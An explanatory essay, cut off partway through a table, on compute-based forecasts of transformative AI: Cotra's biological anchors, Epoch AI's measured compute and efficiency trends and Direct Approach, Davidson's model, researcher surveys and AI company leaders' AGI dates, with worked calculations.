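# Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI: biological anchors, Epoch AI's models and Davidson's takeoff model

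## What do compute-based models predict, and what do surveys and AI company leaders say?

Compute-based forecasts of advanced AI estimate how much computation would be enough to train a system of a given ability, then project the year in which some developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, using the human brain and other biological quantities ("biological anchors") to estimate the computation required. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published a model called the Direct Approach in 2023. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, published a model the same year in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. A forecast's median is the year by which it gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving. Including later revisions, the medians of these models range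 from 2029 to 2052.

AI researchers and company leaders also give dates, mostly without an explicit model. In large surveys, researchers' answers have tended to fall around the middle of this century or well beyond it. Leaders of the top AI companies now give dates in the late 2020s.

### Training compute and the shared equation

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by feeding it batches of examples and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its answers. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

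*Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, explains the forecasting step in terms of price. In 2021, training a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days or months of thinking would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But computing gets cheaper, better methods need less of it, and AI companies' budgets grow, perhaps to $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date is the year in which a company could afford the training.

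All three models track that meeting point with the same product, calculated for the largest training run of each year:

> effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year and reaches 10 when developers can get the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Effective compute is therefore physical compute converted to its base-year equivalent. The training requirement is the compute that would be enough to train the target system with base-year algorithms. The forecast date is when effective compute passes the training requirement.

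A rough calculation shows how the compute requirement and the growth rate affect the forecast date. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* assumes that a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,500 times more. The essay cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance on a standard image recognition test halves every nine months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. If spending also doubled each year and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year (both rates are only for illustration), effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year and pass the requirement in about four years. Because this growth is exponential, a requirement a thousand times larger would delay the date by only about three and a half years. A slowdown in growth would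 matter much more, and spending cannot double every year for long, because seventeen doublings would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to roughly the annual output of the world economy.

Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters spread their probability over values that span many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In its simplest form, the chance that the system arrives by year *t* is the chance that the requirement is no larger than what a developer can afford by then:

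> P(arrival by year *t*) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute in year *t*)

Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's report as giving a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 (the report's median was 2052) and about 80% by 2100. The Epoch AI essay estimates a 47% chance before 2043.

The equation has no term for data or researchers. Epoch AI defends leaving out data by citing a finding that developers make the best use of a compute budget when they increase network size and training data at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times the data. The essay also tentatively suggests that better algorithms may depend on computing power, because researchers need it for their experiments. Karnofsky concedes that paying for computing does not by itself provide a way for a system to practise a hard task an enormous number of times, and that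 arranging this may prove prohibitively difficult. He still thinks the method is more likely to give dates that are too late than too early, since someone may find a far cheaper route than brute-force training.

The models forecast different milestones. Cotra and the Direct Approach forecast transformative AI (TAI), AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Other people define AGI differently, so each date below needs its definition next to it.

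### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023 the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for the address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and reached 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

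Their main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves of the 1,714 people who answered. The averaged curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. (So 2047 is a property of the average curve, and not the answer of the middle respondent.)

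They also asked 774 people when all occupations would become fully automatable, again in the sense of feasibility. Here the 50% year was 2116.

These two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made of tasks, or is itself one big task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have thought only of physical work when they read "occupations", or may have thought about adoption rather than feasibility. Answering questions about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may also have changed respondents' expectations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round with 352 respondents, also found a gap, with full automation of labor forecast to be 122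 years away, much later than HLMI.

A smaller change of wording also moved the date by many years. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey can't settle whether AGI is nearer to 2040 or 2060.

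Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust, since the wording stayed nearly the same. The median HLMI forecast moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, it moved thirteen years, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor fell from 2164 to 2116. Even the 2023 question format that produced later forecasts gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 figure.

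The survey also has some bearing on the premise of the compute-based models. Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress the past decade would have lost with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have hurt most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt least, but the differences were modest. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of the AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This is a harder challenge to the models, but it does not refute them, since all three allow for better algorithms, though they assume that the improvements come as a fairly steady gain in efficiency.

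The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

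That condition makes the date look earlier than it is. Including the one-fifth probability of "not before 2100" puts the overall median in roughly the later 2050s, an approximation because medians from many people do not combine exactly. The question also asks when a majority of panelists will agree, which may be later than the event itself. An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, another forum post, objected that the institute had asked what share of panelists would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario and then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its document but maintained that the main findings stood.

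Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes earlier work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests.

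Survey results depend on who answers as much as on the wording. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, but under an easier definition that covered only cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI tests and too low on company revenue. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the median forecast for AGI was 2033 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site with its own four-part definition of AGI.

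### What company leaders say

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal to expect AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for judging such a system, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His estimate has moved quickly. According to a Chinese news report on the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he called AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one.

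Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June, Amodei (2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*) wrote that it is likely to arrive if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means by mid-2027 to mid-2028. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. Amodei's forecast rests on much the same premise as the compute-based models but assumes a far smaller compute requirement than Cotra had in mind. In September, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He called on companies to slow down, which would delay the arrival of powerful AI.

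Some critics attribute AI company leaders' forecasts partly to financial incentives. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that marketing lies behind some of the grandest claims. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a chief executive's incentives outweigh any amount of intelligence, and that the dates they give are weak evidence. The commenter offers 2116 as the expert alternative, but the same survey produced a date of 2047 when the question was worded differently. The track record of prominent predictions gives the critics some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores such predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by Sam Altman, the head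 of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This is thin evidence, because the site had settled only five predictions, chose them itself, and counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss.

AI company leaders are worth listening to because they see models and training results months before outsiders do. They also decide how much their companies spend on the next training run, which is one of the three terms in the equation. And a plea to slow the whole industry, including Anthropic, would be an odd way to promote a company. These reasons don't make the leaders' dates reliable, but they do suggest that the forecasts are more than advertising, especially on the current pace of progress, where inside knowledge matters most.

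### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Made | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | TAI | 2052 |
| Cotra, personal update | 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Davidson, takeoff model | 2023 | AGI: about 100% of cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Direct Approach, revised | late 2023 | TAI | 2029 |
| Rerun of Davidson's model | 2025 | AGI, as in Davidson | about 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Every task / all occupations | 2060 / 2164 |
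| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task / all occupations | 2047 / 2116 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | No median; mid-2027 to mid-2028 if scaling holds |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | No median; late 2028 to late 2029 |

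Not all the models fall between the researchers and the company leaders, since Cotra's 2052 is later than the researchers' 2047. That comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, who wrote three years before the survey. The 2016 and 2022 surveys gave 2061 and 2060, so researchers in 2020 would probably have given a similar date, and 2052 was early by the standards of the time. Each model from 2020 to 2023 gives an earlier date than the HLMI survey conducted closest to it, by only four years for Davidson's and by about twenty for Cotra's update.

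Some of the spread comes from differences in what is being forecast. HLMI covers every task, including manual work, and respondents in 2023 thought it would take 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house. The definitions used by Davidson, LEAP and Hassabis exclude manual work. Someone could consistently expect AGI in 2032 and HLMI in 2047 if they thought robotics would take another 15 years. TAI could come before or after AGI because it depends on AI's effect on the world. A system short of AGI might transform the economy if it automated enough research, while a full AGI might take years to do so if companies and governments were slow to use it.

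## How did biological anchors arrive at 2052, and what did the method get wrong?

The training requirement was the hardest input to Cotra's forecast because in 2020 nobody had trained anything close to transformative AI, so there was no trend to extrapolate. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) started from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computation went into producing one. Producing a brain could mean one person's growing up or the whole of animal evolution, and the computation involved differs by more than ten orders of magnitude between the two. Cotra therefore made six estimates, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

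### The six anchors

Epoch AI's visual summary of the report gives the weights and medians below. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Takes about as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like network; each data point covers 1 to 1,000 seconds | 15% | 10³² |
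| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each data point covers about 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each data point covers about 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Takes as much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
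| None of these | All six figures are too low | 10% | none |

Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times the figure a direct calculation gives. Her central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years (a billion seconds). That is only about three times what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and it would have cost $10 million at the price Cotra assumed. If so little compute were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI already. Machines also tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Even after adjusting the figure upward for these reasons, Cotra gave this anchor the lowest weight.

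For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total computation is about 17 orders of magnitude more than Google used to train PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022.

For the other four anchors, Cotra assumed that the finished system would need roughly the processing power of a brain, then worked out how much training such a system would take.

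### The training formula

For these four anchors Cotra used one formula:

> training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. K and α come from experiments on how data needs grow with network size.
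- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. A data point here means enough experience to tell whether a change to the model improved it.

Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She derived P, the number of parameters, from F. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations per pass (the processing of one input). Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Together, these figures imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses (the connections between nerve cells).

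With α at 0.8, P^α is about 4 × 10¹¹. The report's median data requirement is about 22 trillion data points, which implies a K of roughly 60. If each data point takes a year, H is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and the formula gives

> 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP

This is close to the table's figure for the long horizon. With a horizon of half a minute the result is about a million times smaller, or 7 × 10³⁰. (The table has 10³² for the short horizon, probably because Cotra moved probability away from the lowest values at a later step.)

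Cotra was less sure of H than of any other input, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her example of a short horizon is a customer service system. A call lasts a few minutes at most, and much of the training is learning to write sensible English, where almost every word gives feedback. The case for a long horizon is that transformative AI may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, such as learning a difficult new skill from scratch. To train that ability directly, a developer might have to let the model try to learn an entire skill before finding out whether it had become better at learning.

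### From compute to a date

Cotra expected a burst of spending up to 2025 and projected steady trends from then on. The price of computing and the compute needed for a given result would each halve about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Effective compute would therefore grow each year by a factor of

> 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

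At that rate, ten orders of magnitude take about 26 years.

However, Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, citing projects such as the Manhattan Project as precedents. For the United States in 2020, that was about $210 billion. Spending that started at $1 billion in 2025 would reach this cap in about 15 years, after which effective compute would grow by only 1.7 times a year. Growth of ten orders of magnitude would therefore take about 32 years in total. Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would stop falling after a drop of six orders of magnitude, but that limit is about 50 years away, so it hardly affects the median.

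These numbers give a date close to the published one. The anchor weights put the middle of the distribution near 10³⁵ FLOP. A $1 billion training run in 2025 would have supplied a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, counting five years of algorithmic progress. Closing the gap of almost eight orders of magnitude takes about 23 years, which gives 2048. Cotra's full calculation, which also limits algorithmic progress separately for each anchor, gave 2052.

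The model's probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Most of the remaining 22% presumably comes from the evolution anchor and from the 10% that Cotra set aside, since both call for more compute than anyone is likely to afford this century. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near term, when regulation or other obstacles might cause delays, and too low for the long term, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

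### Cotra's later estimates

In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her median moved to 2040, and she put the probability by 2050 at 60%.

The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly help to build the rest. If human researchers needed ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut this to one year.

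The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected long ones mainly because a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. A system for AI research might not need this ability, since it could train on the enormous supply of existing code. Moving from the medium to the short horizon cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 300, equivalent to six years of growth at the rate above.

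She also found that her figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. Correcting a tenfold error moves the forecast by only about two and a half years, so it explains little of the change from 2052 to 2040.

By contrast, the 2022 finding that network size and training data should grow at about the same rate implies a later date, because it makes α equal to 1 and so raises the training requirement for a network of fixed size. Some readers found it odd that discovering a better way to train models would put transformative AI further off. This happens only because Cotra fixed the network's size by comparison with the brain. A smaller network trained on more data might do just as well, so the readers' objection seems right.

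Readers also noticed that the new probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending was growing unsustainably fast, so if the boom did not produce transformative AI, the yearly chance of developing it would fall once spending levelled off. She accepted that the exact timing was uncertain.

Her more recent statements concern other milestones but suggest even earlier dates. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. In an 80,000 Hours interview released in February, she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the same blog,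 that she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out the automation of AI research in the near future. In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that new evidence from inside Anthropic, taken at face value, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

### Criticisms and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. He thought the brain's use of computation didn't indicate how much an artificial system would need, because the two work so differently. He also expected a new method to make the calculation obsolete before the forecast date. If current methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones.

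Karnofsky answered that the report aimed to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, because any cheaper route than brute-force training would bring the date forward. This defends the calculation well, but it is a weaker defence of 2052 as a median. If the method gives a late bound, a best guess should be noticeably earlier, yet Cotra said in 2022 that the model's output had been close to her overall view at the time.

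Scott Alexander, a blogger who had written about the report when it was new, returned to this dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that the new method has not appeared. Gains since 2020 have come mostly from more compute and steady improvements, much as Cotra assumed, and he does not consider models that "think" for longer before answering a large enough break to count. But Yudkowsky had said that transformative AI could come early either because current methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because someone would replace them. Alexander thinks the first is happening, which would make Yudkowsky right that Cotra's date was too late but wrong about the likely reason.

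Other critics pointed out that the evolution anchor omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate one. On the other hand, engineers can search for good designs far more efficiently than natural selection does. The omission barely affects the median, because 10⁴¹ FLOP was already out of reach for most of the century and the anchor has only a tenth of the weight.

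Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, would continue. If the price keeps falling for long enough, even a very wasteful way of building AI becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out what follows from them is still useful.

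Cotra's numbers give some support to Nostalgebraist, since the forecast depended heavily on cheaper chips, though less so for the anchors that need less compute. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, the ten orders of magnitude that take 32 years under the spending cap would take about 64 years. Nostalgebraist's passing remark that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research proved more important.

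Some also suspected that users could get any date they liked from the model. Another forecaster put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen the parameters afterwards. He replied that the parameters came first and that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Some users may have started with a date and others with the parameters. Either way, the anchors alone did not fix the date, since two people could accept the same framework and differ by twenty years.

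### Where Alexander locates the error

Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best of the newer models needed 44 times less compute, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

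Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been competing directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances in several separate areas, such as language, vision and movement. She acknowledged that many readers would want to change the adjustment, and that some would adjust in the opposite direction.

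Cotra should have adjusted her estimate of algorithmic progress upward, not downward. She assumed a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, while Alexander cites a measured gain of about threefold. He explains that later work found measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the possible savings in compute, but many more remained to be found at the frontier.

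Without Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress, the rough calculation that gave 2048 would have given about 2040 with the unadjusted 16-month figure and about 2033 with a threefold yearly gain. Alexander reaches a similar date for AGI, about 2030, using a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with measured growth rates.

By comparison, he finds that the choice of anchor mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full mixture. He also argues that the shortest and longest horizons were both wrong, citing METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. This argument is less secure because METR tests finished models, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model trained on short feedback may still complete long tasks.

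Another fault was that Cotra used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, although she spread her probability for the training requirement over many orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that this made the forecast overconfident. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. A range of rates would have put more probability on early dates. With fixed rates, the model gave less than a 10% chance to the years around 2030, which Alexander now places in the middle of expert debate.

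## What did Epoch AI's measured trends and Direct Approach change?

Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's measurements imply a rate of 12 times or more. Its researchers also proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the training requirement from the prediction errors of language models instead of from the brain. The new growth rates brought the forecast date forward far more than the new requirement did.

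### Measured growth in compute

AI companies often keep the compute behind their models secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. For a language model, a good approximation is

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of statistics updated in November, puts the growth of training compute at 5 times a year since 2020, based on the five largest language models at any time. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. An earlier estimate for a wider set of notable models was 4.1.

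This growth comes from two terms of the shared equation. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 the computing that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The product is roughly 5. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 were lower, at 1.4 for spending and 1.3 for computing per dollar.

### Measured growth in efficiency

The usual figure for algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

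> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and every other letter except N and D is a constant. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most forecasters round to 3.

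Compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. At that rate, it takes about 9 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude, compared with 26 years at Cotra's initial rate.

### Doubts about the efficiency figure

Ho and colleagues warned against taking their trend too literally. The trend implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in nine years, but their data showed no gain as large as 10,000 times. They suspected that some improvements work only in large models.

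Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this suspicion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time, retrained it and measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017. Even when they included other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

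They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced LSTMs, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, reaching a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the compute typically used in 2023. A better balance between network size and data multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers and the better balance accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

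The equation treats efficiency as a separate trend, but if much of the efficiency gain comes from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, slower compute growth will also slow efficiency gains. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold a year to twofold. If efficiency still improves threefold a year, the two combined take 13 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude. If efficiency growth falls in proportion, they take more than 18.

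Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that this finding rests on extrapolating from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude. He adds that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the standard measure is wrong but suggests that the pattern may have arisen because developers expected to build large models and looked for methods that suit them. If compute became scarce, developers might look for and find other methods.

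Newer estimates of the yearly gain vary widely:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times, holding data and network size fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3 times from the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of running models, so it supports the training figure only indirectly.
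- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, finds rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.
- Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He includes the further training that follows a model's main run, and thinks most of the gain may come from better data.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that has matched each level of ability so far.

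The MIRI figure is the least suitable for forecasting a first arrival. Matching an existing model can be much easier than surpassing it, because a developer can train on the stronger model's answers. Still, the dates are less uncertain than the listed figures. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute takes 11 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude when efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, and 6 years when it improves by a factor of 10.

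### Limits to scaling

Epoch AI expects the trends in compute to continue through 2030. Electricity supply has not stopped them so far. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, and developers can build one of that size in roughly two years.

Training time will limit the growth of training compute sooner. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4 times a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, developers would do better to wait for better chips and methods than to train for longer. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

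The supply of chips may therefore become the main constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown only 2.5 times a year. The leading companies can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that these companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow little faster than chip production. Speeding up production would be hard because the industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, an increase of ten orders of magnitude would take a little over 11 years, still far less time than in Cotra's model.

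Epoch AI argued in 2023 that the supply of low-quality internet text for training would last until at least 2030 and possibly 2050, and that models could generate more data. It was less confident about tasks that need scarce data, such as robotics.

### How the Direct Approach works

The Direct Approach is a version of the Turing test. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent, since the expert would notice any lack of skill. A competent model could still fail the test, because a program can play superb chess in an obviously inhuman way. Their test case is the scientific paper, because automating science would probably transform the economy.

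The scaling law gives the compute a model needs to pass. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, A/N^α + B/D^β, is the gap between the model's predictions and human text. It also equals the average evidence an ideal judge gets from one token of human text about who wrote it, measured as a change in the natural log of the odds.

The judge begins at even odds and reads until 90% confident. That means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must add up to ln 9, or about 2.2. A human judge misses many clues and needs *s* times as much text, where *s* is the "slowdown factor". The length of text needed to expose the model is therefore

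> tokens = s × ln 9 ÷ (A/N^α + B/D^β)

Suppose the model must survive 20,000 tokens with a judge 50 times slower than the ideal. The gap can then be no larger than 50 × 2.2 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.0055. DeepMind's paper gives A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the cheapest way to get the gap that small is a network of about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ parameters trained on 2.2 × 10¹⁸ tokens:

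> 6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁵) × (2.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Halving the gap multiplies the compute by about 90, so modest changes in the inputs have large effects:

| Version of the example | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| As above | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| A = 306, as on Epoch's forecast page (probably a misprint) | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| Evidence threshold of 0.8 × ln 9 | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 1 × 10³⁹ |
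| Judge 290 times slower than ideal | 3 × 10²⁹ |

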